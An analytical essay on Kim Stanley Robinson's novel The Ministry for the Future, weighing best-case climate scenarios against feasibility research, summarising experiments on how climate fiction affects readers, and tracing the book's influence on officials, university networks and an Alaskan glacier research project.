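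Jewell and Cherp also ask for whom something is feasible. A study written for a government should treat that government as free to choose, and treat voters, companies and foreign states as limits on what it can do. They cite Jesse Jenkins, who estimated that the highest carbon price American businesses and households would tolerate was about a hundredth of the damage the carbon does. He concluded that the government needed other policies as well. As a novelist, Robinson doesn't have to make this distinction, because he decides what the voters, the bankers and the Saudis all do. A real planner controls one of them at most. Fukuyama's complaint about the novel makes more sense if it means that each actor could choose what Robinson wants but none can choose it for the others.

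In an earlier article, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp compared the costs of an action with people's capacity to bear them. They warned that dwelling on benefits and motives confuses what is desirable with what is feasible. Their example was an alliance of countries, cities and states that had promised to stop burning coal unless they captured the carbon. Most of the countries in it had little coal, or had power stations near the end of their lives. Their promises covered less than 1 percent of the future emissions from coal plants already running worldwide. Robinson also relies on groups of willing countries, and this evidence suggests that such countries are often the ones with the least to give up.

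One way to estimate feasibility is to look at similar cases. Kahneman learned the value of this when he was helping to write a school textbook in Israel. His team expected to finish in about two years, but a colleague recalled that around 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. Kahneman called an estimate based on the details of the project itself the "inside view" and one based on similar projects the "outside view". Robinson's novel takes the inside view almost entirely. Jewell and Cherp want researchers to combine the two by plotting a proposed policy alongside past cases, to see how far it would go beyond anything people have done.

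The closest precedent for the carbon coin may be the special drawing right, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund creates and that its members can exchange for one another's currencies. In August 2021 the fund issued about $650 billion worth to help countries through the pandemic. The amount was small enough for the US Treasury to agree without a vote in Congress. So governments can create a very large amount of an international asset in an emergency. But the fund distributed it in proportion to each country's financial stake, so most of it went to rich countries, and no country had to leave oil in the ground to receive its share. Paying it out for carbon would require changing the fund's founding treaty, which the United States has enough votes to block. This precedent makes the carbon coin look less absurd than Fukuyama's phrase suggests, but still very difficult.

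### Experts also assume that things go right

It would be unfair to criticize only the novelist for assuming that things go right. In Falling Walls' 2026 interview *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, Jewell said that climate policy rests on scenarios in which technologies grow as fast as people need them to. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* presents the 2023 version of DICE, a well-known economic model. Every scenario in the paper assumes that all countries take part with the same comprehensive carbon price, which the paper calls "highly optimistic". Even with that assumption, the model could not keep warming below 1.5°C, because emissions would have had to fall almost to zero within five years. That would have required either an implausibly fast clean-up or the loss of about three-quarters of the world's economic output.

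Many hopeful scenarios fail when researchers apply limits based on real experience. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* checked the scenarios collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's panel of climate scientists, against realistic growth rates for equipment that captures carbon dioxide and buries it. Only 10 percent of all the scenarios passed, and only 4 percent of those that met the 1.5°C goal. The highest credible amount of carbon dioxide captured by 2100 fell from 1,428 billion tonnes to 589 billion, which averages about 8 billion tonnes a year from 2030. Robinson's characters need to remove at least 19 billion tonnes a year by the 2050s, so forests, soils and kelp would have to remove more than half of that.

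Government quality also affects the odds. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, 2024) limited how fast countries could cut emissions according to how effective their governments were. According to a summary by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, this lowered the best chance of keeping warming below 1.6°C to between 10 and 50 percent. Using less energy made it cheaper to stay below 2°C but did little to improve the odds for 1.6°C. The width of the 10 to 50 percent range is a reason not to quote precise odds for a story like Robinson's, in which far more depends on politics.

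The IPCC uses "best case" as a technical grade. According to *Global fossil fuel reduction pathways under different climate mitigation strategies and ambitions*, researchers score each part of a scenario from 1 to 3, giving higher scores to changes that raise more concern about feasibility, then average the scores for each type of obstacle. An average below 1.5 is "plausible", one above 2.5 is "unprecedented", and anything in between is "best case". Modelers must state their assumptions in numbers before anyone can grade a scenario, which is an advantage over fiction, but a novelist can include a coup, a strike or a change of heart, which the models mostly leave out.

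### The worst case

People who plan for catastrophes need a different kind of scenario. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. It cited word counts of IPCC reports, which showed that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its likelihood justified. One of its sources is titled *Betting on the best case*. Kemp and colleagues attributed the neglect to the focus on the Paris Agreement's targets, a scientific culture that avoids drama, and the difficulty of studying several disasters at once.

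Their argument uses a rule called minimax, under which a planner picks the option whose worst result is least bad, even if that result is unlikely. Suppose a coastal city is choosing between a high sea wall and a low one. The low wall is cheaper and works well if the sea rises slowly, but thousands drown if it rises fast, so a planner using minimax would choose the high wall. Now suppose the city's engineers read Robinson's novel and learn that pumping water from beneath Antarctic glaciers might slow the rise. This improves the best result for both walls, but the pumping might fail, so the worst results stay the same and the city should still build the high wall.

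Minimax is so cautious that a planner who always followed it would spend enormous sums on remote dangers. Kemp and colleagues also mention ranking options by a weighted combination of their best and worst results. A best case does affect the decision under that rule, but the planner has to choose how much weight to give it and can't get that figure from a novel.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that extreme scenarios already get plenty of attention. They found that the highest-emission scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, made up about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They also thought frightening predictions could do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's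 one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that research on catastrophe might make climate change look unsolvable, and wanted communities to help develop solutions.

Kemp and colleagues argued in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that studying a high-emission scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe, because moderate warming could also end in disaster if societies were fragile or responded badly. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. If each layer independently had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5 percent.

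This reverses the calculation for Robinson's story, where every turn must go right, because a single failed layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Connections between the layers matter too. If each layer kept its 99 percent chance of going right but failures tended to happen together, the chance of at least one failure would be below 5 percent, and the chance of several at once would be higher than if the layers failed independently.

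Burgess and colleagues make a good case against treating implausible emissions as the expected outcome. But they agree that catastrophes deserve study, and their evidence about forced sterilisation counts against bad policies more than against knowing the risks. Hopeful stories can also lead to bad policies. A government that expected geoengineering to work as smoothly as it does in the novel might not consider what would happen if the aerosol flights suddenly stopped. Kemp and colleagues note that solar geoengineering could improve the typical outcome while making the worst one worse.

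### What to use a best case for

A best case is most useful to a planner looking for options. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that designing a new international fund would cost $10 million, and that governments have a 5 percent chance of adopting it, which would bring benefits worth $1 billion. The expected benefit is $50 million, five times the cost of the design work, so the work is worthwhile even though governments probably won't adopt the fund. The novel is a good source of options because Robinson repeatedly identifies jobs that no real institution does, such as paying oil states to stop selling oil or representing people who are not yet born.

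A best-case story can also help a planner set aims. A government that considers only what current politics allows may never ask what it would do after a disaster, when more becomes possible. Such a government can measure itself against Robinson's carbon dioxide peak of 470 parts per million. But Táíwò's objection and the growth of solar power both suggest that it shouldn't treat one author's best case as the limit of what people can achieve.

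For a budget, though, a finance minister needs estimates of the likely cost and income, preferably based on what happened to similar projects, and some money in reserve. A minister who counted on the $1 billion from that fund would be wrong nineteen times in twenty. A Pacific island's government needs the same kind of estimate when deciding whether to count on foreign aid for a sea wall, since rich countries have often paid late or paid less than they promised.

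Planners have to base safety margins on bad outcomes. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys the electricity supply shortly before a deadly heat wave. Robinson's first chapter describes a similar scenario, in which the power fails during extreme heat. A hospital in Uttar Pradesh could use that chapter to work out how much generator fuel to store and how many patients it could keep cool without the grid. The later chapters, in which the world recovers, would not help with either.

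## What surveys and experiments show about readers

A story can change what readers believe, how they feel, which policies they say they support, and what they do, but these don't always change together. Someone can cry over a climate novel and then vote, shop and fly as before, so a study that measures only feelings provides little evidence about action.

### Who reads climate fiction

*The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) reports the first survey of the genre's readers. In September 2016, Schneider-Mayerson recruited 161 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. Each had read at least one of 19 works of climate fiction and had to describe its plot. For comparison, he asked 205 randomly chosen users of the site about their age, politics and concern about the climate.

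| | Climate fiction readers | Random users of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Concerned about climate change a great deal or a fair amount | 72.3% | 57.4% |

Worried people may be more likely to pick up climate novels, so the last row doesn't establish that the novels make people worry. Researchers call this problem self-selection. For example, if 100 of a town's 500 worried residents and 50 of its 500 unworried residents read a novel that changes nobody's mind, 67 percent of the novel's readers will be worried, compared with 47 percent of everyone else. Schneider-Mayerson accepts that reading may have made some people more concerned, but he thinks many were concerned already, because the subject of these books is usually clear from the back cover.

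Praise from readers of *The Ministry for the Future* doesn't show how the book affected them, because people who choose a 106-chapter novel about climate policy probably cared about the subject before they read it.

Most people in the survey said their book had helped them picture the future. The picture was usually grim, and only 26 percent of the answers about how the book made them feel were even slightly positive. One reader of *Ultimatum*, a thriller about climate talks between China and the United States, wondered whether humans were "the type of species that deserves it".

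Almost half had discussed their book with friends or family. This may be one of the more useful effects, because Edward Maibach and colleagues found in 2016 that 57 percent of Americans interested in global warming rarely or never talked about it with the people close to them.

Readers mostly reported small actions. A teacher in Texas reconsidered her priorities after reading *Flight Behavior*, Barbara Kingsolver's novel about displaced butterflies, and started using recyclable shopping bags. In January 2018 Schneider-Mayerson asked 86 readers of *The Water Knife*, Paolo Bacigalupi's thriller about drought in the American Southwest, to rank responses to climate change by effectiveness. Recycling came first by a wide margin, voting on climate grounds came fourth and protesting came ninth. A comparison group of 183 people gave similar rankings, so the novel's readers had no better idea than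 that group of what would help. Readers might learn more from Robinson's novel, since so much of it is about remedies, but governments and central banks would have to carry out most of them.

About 15 of the original 161 people answered questions about *Forty Signs of Rain*, the first novel in Robinson's earlier climate trilogy, which also describes political responses in detail. One very liberal reader came away feeling "that would suck, but it'll probably never happen". A religious conservative who had read it for a class called it a joke, because God had promised not to flood the Earth again.

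A frightening story can also turn readers against its victims. Schneider-Mayerson reports in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* that when *The Water Knife* contrasted rich people in comfortable buildings with refugees outside, as many readers felt grateful for their own comfort as felt troubled by the inequality. One reader, a cashier who described himself as very liberal, was frightened by what people without water might do to him. Robinson's novel has 140 million refugees, so some of its readers might react the same way.

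### Two short stories, one month later

An experiment avoids self-selection because the researchers decide who reads what. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reported the first experiment on climate fiction. According to *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* (Weber, 2024), the researchers divided more than 2,000 Americans into three groups. The participants came from the "concerned" and "cautious" categories of a Yale classification of the public that runs from "alarmed" to "dismissive".

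The first group read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", in which a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk about global warming on a plane while another passenger has a heart attack. The second read Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future Southwest where water is scarce. The third read a David Foster Wallace story with no environmental theme.

Both climate stories strengthened people's belief that global warming would cause more droughts, poverty and refugees. Their readers also worried more and were more likely to expect to suffer harm themselves. Schneider-Mayerson describes the effects as small to medium. By the usual convention, a small effect means that a randomly chosen person who had read a climate story would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 56% of the time, and a medium effect means about 64%.

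When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Most of the effect had gone, though some may have remained that the experiment was too small to detect.

Schneider-Mayerson expects a whole novel to have a larger and longer effect than one short story, and thinks that hearing similar messages from many sources would make them stick. This is a reasonable guess, though evidence from longer works is mixed. In 2011 Rachel Howell published a study of people who saw *The Age of Stupid*, a film in which a man in the ruined world of 2055 looks back at the present, much as Robinson's narrators do. Viewers left the cinema more concerned and more motivated to act, but these effects had not lasted 10 to 14 weeks later. A 2013 study by Julia Hormes and colleagues of students who read Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma* was more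 encouraging. Some of the changes in their attitudes to food lasted a year, although others faded. However, Pollan's book is non-fiction, and other people at the students' university were discussing it too.

According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate*, the two short stories affected readers partly by absorbing them, and sometimes by making them identify with a character. *The Ministry for the Future* could be less effective in this way, because many of its chapters have an unnamed narrator who disappears after a few pages. Frank's chapter about the heat wave is probably more absorbing than the minutes of a meeting about carbon coins, so readers may remember the heat wave better than the proposed solution.

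### Hope and fear in the same novel

In at least one experiment, Jagadish Thaker of the University of Queensland and his colleagues gave readers in India and the United States passages from Robinson's novel itself. They published the results in the journal *Poetics*. According to Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025), they were interested in "ambitopian" fiction, which combines frightening events with reasons for hope.

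Malecki's conference abstract, *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes*, describes the design of what appears to be the same project. It compares hopeful fiction, frightening fiction and a combination of the two with a control group, using people who were already alarmed or concerned about the climate. The researchers predicted that hopeful or frightening passages alone would make people less willing to act, and that only the combination would make them more willing.

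The results partly supported the prediction. In both countries the mixed passages produced hope as well as fear, and in India these emotions in turn strengthened readers' intention to act. But Haelterman reports in *Does Climate Fiction Actually Help Us?* that frightening fiction made the American readers want to act, the opposite of the prediction. The overall effect was small.

This effect is indirect. The researchers could randomly choose who read which passage, but not who felt hopeful. If the passages made people more hopeful, and more hopeful people also said they would do more, a statistical model will attribute some of that willingness to the story. But hopeful people may differ in other ways, such as having more free time or more politically active friends. An indirect effect can also appear when the story's readers are, on average, hardly more willing to act than the control group.

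The countries may differ because the novel's worst disaster happens in India, and Indians respond to it successfully. Indian readers may see fellow citizens taking charge, while American readers see a distant catastrophe. The two groups also differed in politics, income and experience of heat, which could also explain the result.

A few passages can't reproduce the effect of the whole book. Someone who reads the heat wave followed by a success is afraid for a few minutes and then relieved, but a reader of the full novel has to get through hundreds of pages of strikes, failed meetings and murders before carbon dioxide begins to fall, and may well stop before then.

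*Hope or fear?* reports an experiment in which 142 children listened to either hopeful or fearful passages from *The Last Bear*, Hannah Gold's climate novel for young readers. Their attitudes did not change, and their intention to act on climate change fell slightly in both groups. Both groups heard a climate story, so something other than the story, such as boredom with the questions, might have caused the fall.

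### Whether hope makes people act or relax

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies on what happens when people think about an ideal society. In the first, a survey, people who were more inclined to utopian thinking were also more inclined to want change and to criticise the society they lived in. But they were also more inclined towards "compensation", which means using the ideal society as an escape from the real one.

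In the second study, an experiment, people prompted to think about a utopia expressed stronger intentions to change and criticise their society. In the third, Fernando and colleagues found evidence for a possible explanation called "mental contrasting", in which a person first imagines the ideal and then compares present society with it. Seeing how much is missing seems to be what motivates people.

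Earlier research on personal goals had similar results. In 1991 Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women in a weight-loss programme for a year. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost less. The study was tiny and can't prove that daydreaming caused the smaller weight loss. Still, it separates expectations from daydreams, though people call both hope. Expecting to succeed can be a reason to make an effort, but people who enjoy an imagined success may feel less need to work for it.

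*The Ministry for the Future* encourages mental contrasting better than most utopias because it begins in the reader's own decade and shows the obstacles to reaching a better future. But readers could also use its late chapters, with their airships and returning wildlife, as an escape.

In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported that people who read about real progress in cutting emissions were less motivated to help than people who read a gloomier message. The good news made climate change seem less dangerous and less distressing. After 20 million deaths in the first chapter, Robinson's readers are unlikely to conclude that climate change is harmless, but they might conclude that somebody will eventually deal with it.

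In an American survey that Jennifer Marlon and colleagues published in 2019, people whose hope rested on human action, such as others starting to take the problem seriously, supported climate policy more and were readier to take part in politics. People who expected God or nature to solve the problem were less willing to do either. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, these hopes may have been a result of people's politics rather than a cause. Robinson's solution comes entirely from human beings, which is a point in its favour, but most readers can't do what his central bankers and pilots do.

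*Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* argues that a dystopia, like a utopia, can guide people, because it shows them what to avoid. Fear may have guided the American readers of Robinson's darker passages in this way.

From these results, hope seems more likely to lead people to act when they can see how far they are from the goal and have something to do about it, and more likely to make them complacent when they take it to mean that the danger has shrunk or that others have it under control. The results don't support a general rule that hope has either effect.

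### Stories and political violence

The Children of Kali succeed in the novel, so it matters whether violent fiction changes what readers think is justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested this with *The Hunger Games*, in which teenagers rebel against a cruel government. In three experiments, some people read extracts and watched clips from the series before answering questions, while others answered without seeing either. The first experiment used adults of various ages, and the other two mostly used students.

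Everyone then rated how far certain actions were justified "if a government is perceived as unjust". The table shows average ratings from 550 people, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

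The fiction raised approval of violence by six or seven points but not approval of civil disobedience. It also did not reduce trust in politicians, although many critics blame dystopian stories for cynicism.

Jones and Paris also tested whether any violent material would have the same effect. In the third experiment, one group read and watched a factual account of violent protests in Thailand. They rated violent protest at 23, compared with 30 for the *Hunger Games* group. This suggests that the story had an effect that the news did not, perhaps because readers sympathised with the rebels and saw no other way out for them. However, the *Hunger Games* group did not differ clearly from people who had seen nothing, who averaged 25.

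Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to call a result significant. The result for armed rebellion in the combined sample would still be significant under a stricter test, but the other results are less certain.

Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average answer was much nearer "never" than "always", and thinking a rebellion justified is very different from joining one. Robinson's novel could have a weaker effect, because its governments are more often negligent than cruel and he gives the killers little attention. It could also have a stronger effect, because the violence reduces emissions and readers live in a world with the same airlines and coal plants. Nobody seems to have tested how the novel affects attitudes to sabotage, which planners who hand it out should keep in mind.

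### What people do

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on climate messages, which tested 11 short exercises and messages suggested by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The researchers asked about people's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information, and also measured how much work they did on a dull task. People searched pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed paid for a real tree.

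| Outcome | What worked best | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel close to home | 2.3% higher |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% higher |
| Sharing information | Frightening facts | 12.1% higher |
| Planting trees | Nothing | None higher, several lower |

Frightening facts were therefore best at getting people to share a post, which takes a second, but they reduced the number of trees that people planted. The messages may have taken time and energy that people needed for the task, or sharing a warning may have felt like doing enough already. The effects were also mostly limited to people who weren't climate sceptics, a limitation that novels share.

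The letter exercise is the closest to Robinson's subject. Participants wrote to a child who would read the letter in 2055, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) instead tested AI-written letters from the future. They randomly gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, a letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter that seemed to come from their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on how much they donated to an environmental charity.

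Two differences probably explain why the 2024 exercise raised policy support and the 2026 letters didn't. Writing a letter makes people think of their own reasons, which may persuade them more than reading someone else's. The 2026 test was also harder, because it compared the parents' letters with a factual report about the climate, while the 2024 test compared the exercise with reading Dickens.

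The second comparison is more useful for judging Robinson's novel, because an official who doesn't read it would probably read a briefing or a scientific report rather than *Great Expectations*. That comparison shows whether a story adds anything to the facts. For the parents, the story added empathy but no measurable action.

### Testing officials with a whole novel

In most of this research, members of the public read short texts. A planner would want to know how a long novel affects officials, who are in a position to copy Robinson's ideas. Poland's National Science Centre describes a programme of 14 forthcoming studies of ordinary readers, including 12 experiments, on who reads climate fiction and how different kinds affect attitudes, beliefs and behaviour.

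Officials might react less than the public because they already know more about the subject, or they might react more because Mary's job resembles theirs. A study would also need to measure more than how worried they became. A finance official who already worries about the climate needs better options and an accurate sense of the odds. The novel could help with the options but distort the official's sense of the odds, since vivid scenarios can seem more likely than they are.

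Researchers can run experiments on people in government. In a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors, chosen at random, about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to start using such letters. The researchers measured what the towns did rather than relying on what the mayors said.

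A direct test of Robinson's novel could work the same way, with four groups of officials from finance, health and disaster agencies. The first would read *The Ministry for the Future*. The second would read a non-fiction book of similar length about the same policies, to show whether the story has any effect beyond that of the ideas. The third would read a frightening climate novel without a recovery, and the fourth would read a novel unrelated to climate. All of them would get paid time to read and the same short briefing on climate risks.

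Before and after reading, the officials would estimate in how many of 100 possible futures central banks would adopt something like the carbon coin. They would also report their emotions and which policies they supported. Then each would write a plan, within a limited budget, for a deadly heat wave. Judges who didn't know what each official had read would count the workable options in each plan and assess its safety margins, such as how much generator fuel it provided for hospitals. The researchers would repeat the questions after a month and again after a year, and check whether the agencies had changed any real plans or budgets.

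Experiments on how Robinson's novel affects officials would have to include everyone assigned a book to read, even people who gave up on page 50. Otherwise self-selection would return, because the officials who finished the novel would be the ones who liked it.

The test would also need nearly 1,600 officials, about 390 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, like the lower end of the range for the two short stories. Because colleagues talk to each other, it would be safer to give everyone in an office the same book, but that would require even more people. A smaller version with only the first two groups would need about 800 officials. It could still show whether readers of the novel came up with more options than readers of the non-fiction book, and whether they bought less generator fuel because they expected things to go right.

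## What officials and experts have done with the novel and similar stories

Nobody has run such a trial, but many officials have read the novel or met its author. By the summer of 2026 Robinson had done more than 600 speaking events since it came out, according to Prengaman's *Kim Stanley Robinson won't read aloud his climate disaster scene* (2026), an Associated Press interview. That figure shows how much people want to hear him. To credit the novel with a policy change, a researcher would also need to identify a particular decision, show that the people who made it drew on the book, and give some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently or later.

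### Invitations and interviews

Nigel Topping, the British official whose job was to get companies, cities and investors to act on the climate, read the novel and invited Robinson to COP26 in Glasgow in 2021. *An Influential Imagination*, Boston University's profile of its former student, says that Topping gave Robinson a pass to every room and that Robinson spoke at 38 events in 12 days. Koko Warner, who then worked for the UN climate convention, met him there. She said his ideas had helped many people in her field imagine a future and "prepare differently and hopefully a bit better".

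Warner was in a good position to judge, but she didn't name a plan that anyone had changed. The best-known decision in Glasgow was a call to phase down coal power, which India, with China's support, had weakened from "phase out" in the last hours. Governments had been arguing about coal for years, and none seems to have credited Robinson with any part of the text.

In 2025, the podcast Outrage + Optimism interviewed Kim Stanley Robinson at COP30 in Brazil, in the zone reserved for official delegates. The episode notes, *Kim Stanley Robinson on Pre Traumatic Imagination* (2025), say that negotiators and ministers have read his work. The claim is credible because one of the podcast's hosts, Christiana Figueres, led the UN talks that produced the Paris Agreement. Even so, COP30's final agreement did not mention fossil fuels.

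In 2023 C2G, an organisation that encouraged governments to discuss how to control geoengineering, asked Robinson whether policymakers were getting useful ideas from the novel. "Mostly no but maybe a little yes," he answered. The experts he met usually wanted to tell him how much more complicated their work was. Finance specialists, for instance, saw the carbon coin as a simple name for a class of instruments that they understood better than he did. He thought the experts took encouragement from the novel because it let them see their inadequate efforts as part of something larger that could succeed. He added that this "might be a political fantasy".

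Encouragement could still matter, because an official who thinks the work is hopeless may do the minimum or leave, while one who stays another ten years may eventually get something done. But that kind of influence doesn't appear in the text of a law, so nobody can confirm it from the public record. C2G had no time to act on the conversation because it closed at the end of that year, as it had long planned.

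In *A Conversation with Kim Stanley Robinson*, the diplomacy journal The Fletcher Forum asked the novelist which of his ideas policymakers should take most seriously. He replied, "They aren't my ideas; they are the world's ideas," then chose direct public investment and laws that steer private money into green work. He gave the Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress had already passed, as a great example. He left out the carbon coin, though he had praised it earlier in the interview.

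Robinson may have been more useful as a visitor who talked to everybody. After his 2023 trip to the World Trade Organization, the OECD and the European Union, he told Mary Murphy, a professor at Maynooth University in Ireland, in an interview that none of the three knew what the others were doing. They discussed how the OECD had agreed on a minimum corporate tax without its staff knowing that the trade organisation was trying to make its own rules fairer. Robinson suggested that such bodies meet and compare plans. A Maynooth conference on how institutions change showed the interview in April 2024. There is no record that the three organisations took up his suggestion.

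### Laws and budgets

No law, treaty or government budget appears to cite the novel. Its influence is most likely to be found in the UN's Declaration on Future Generations, but the declaration's idea of an envoy is older than the book. A 2013 report by the UN secretary-general discussed a high commissioner for future generations, and a 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner with a similar purpose. Robinson's Ministry is a larger and richer version of an idea officials were already considering. Reading the novel may have made some diplomats more willing to support the declaration, but they would have had a text to negotiate even if he had never written it.

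### The ministries in Oxford and Uppsala

Two universities have named organisations after the Ministry. The idea for Oxford's came from a panel discussion with Robinson in June 2022, according to Hertford College's *The Oxford Ministry for the Future*. Its founders were Anette Mikes, a fellow of the college, and Tom Fletcher, a former ambassador who was then the college's principal. At the opening event in June 2024, Fletcher told an audience of academics and diplomats that "the greatest books are the ones that make you act".

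So far the network has mainly held public events. Novelists, artists and researchers have discussed rivers, the Arctic and artificial intelligence, and in April 2025 Robinson and other writers gave a reading to new music by Brian Eno. The network's stated purpose is to give the humanities a stronger voice in discussions of the world's problems. Boston University notes that it won't have the power over policy that its namesake has in the novel, though the fictional Ministry has very little of that power.

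Fredrik Nilsson, a professor of business administration at Uppsala University, attended one of these events during a sabbatical in Oxford. He had not seen novelists and researchers discuss possible futures in this way before, and he started a Swedish version with two colleagues, Jason Crawford and Mats Målqvist. In the university's *Uppsala Ministry for the Future* (2026), Nilsson calls conversation a first step and says he hopes it will lead to change. *Narrating the Living Earth* (2026), the programme for the first event on 9 April 2026, listed the university's vice-chancellor as the opening speaker. The university's *SAVE THE DATE* (2026) announced Robinson as the main speaker for the second event on 17 November, alongside the physicist Ulf Danielsson.

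Both organisations took their name from the novel and probably wouldn't exist without it. What they have added is less clear. Oxford and Uppsala already held many public discussions about the climate, and neither new body has published a policy that a government then adopted. They are most likely to have influence through the people involved. Fletcher, for example, left Oxford in 2024 to run the UN's humanitarian office, where he makes decisions about real disasters, but there is no record of the book leading to any of those decisions.

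### The entrepreneur and the glacier

The novel's most concrete result so far is a research camp in Alaska. Slawek Tulaczyk, a glaciologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggested in a 2008 talk that pumping water from beneath a glacier might slow it down. Science News Explores' *Can engineering save Antarctica's most vulnerable glacier?* reports that Robinson was one of the few non-scientists there, though Boston University says the two first met in 2010. Tulaczyk wanted to hold a workshop on the idea but never got the money. Robinson wrote to him in about 2018 and then put the scheme in the novel, where a glaciologist called Slawek proposes it.

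In 2023 Alex Luebke, a technology entrepreneur who had read the novel, emailed Tulaczyk to ask how he could help. A few months later, Luebke and several scientists held a workshop for 50 people. On the first morning, about half said they opposed engineering glaciers, and the other half, including Tulaczyk, said they were undecided. Luebke later founded the Institute for Glacier Stewardship, a non-profit, with Tulaczyk as head glaciologist.

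Robinson told the story on stage in Sweden in November 2026, and Davour retells it in *Kan science fiction rädda klimatet?* (2026), a commentary in a Swedish science magazine. In this version, Luebke asked the first glaciologist he could find whether the scheme could work, and the man turned out to be its inventor. The coincidence is probably less remarkable than it sounds, because the novel gives the glaciologist's first name and few people in the field share it. Robinson advises the institute, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Science News Explores gives the same sequence of events.

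The institute has not pumped any water yet. In the summer of 2026, twelve people took turns living on the Valerie Glacier, a helicopter flight from the town of Yakutat, to measure its thickness, its movement and the water beneath it. *'How do you buy time?'* (2026), a report by the Alaskan public radio station KYUK, says that it could take years to learn enough even to consider going further, and that the local community will ultimately decide. Residents are interested for a reason that is not in the novel. They fear that the neighbouring Hubbard Glacier will close off a fjord and ruin a valuable fishery, and the researchers want to know whether the Valerie is pushing it that way.

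Research on slowing glaciers would almost certainly have happened without the novel. Scientists had published proposals before 2020, a separate organisation now funds similar work, and a University of Chicago report recommended more research in 2024. But Tulaczyk's own idea had gone unfunded for about fifteen years when Luebke wrote to him, so the novel probably led to this institute's creation and brought fieldwork on the idea forward by some years. Davour calls such concrete consequences unusual for a work of fiction and describes the book as a go-between for people who would not otherwise have met.

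The novel brought an expert's idea to someone who could raise money for it, but it also showed the idea working. Luebke told KYUK that the physics was "pretty straightforward". Martin Truffer, a glaciologist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and a friend of Tulaczyk's, thinks studying the Valerie is worthwhile but sees no realistic chance that the engineering will ever work. Nobody can tell whether Robinson's happy ending added to Luebke's confidence. Luebke does accept that trying to slow a glacier might speed it up, and the institute is taking measurements before it drills, which is a sensible way to treat a best-case scenario.

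### Two films that Ronald Reagan watched

The best-known examples of fiction affecting policy are warnings, and the strongest one is about computer security. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games, the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously*, which links to his presidential library's list of the films he watched.

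The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in an extract from his book *Dark Territory* that Barnes & Noble published. Reagan described the plot at a meeting and asked General John Vessey, the head of the armed forces, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings led to a directive that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive covered the security of the government's telecommunications and computer systems, according to Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare Secrecy*.

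This is much better evidence than an invitation to a conference, because we know who asked the question and when his staff's answer led to a decision. But the government was already working on the problem. The engineer Willis Ware had warned about the danger in 1967, and the National Security Agency had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983, the public learned that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The government would probably have issued some directive eventually, but the film got the president to ask for one sooner.

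Kaplan also reports that the screenwriters had consulted Ware. Like Tulaczyk's idea, Ware's warning reached someone with power through a story, after specialists had discussed it among themselves for years. The result was mixed, because the directive gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers, and Congress passed a law in 1987 to limit that role.

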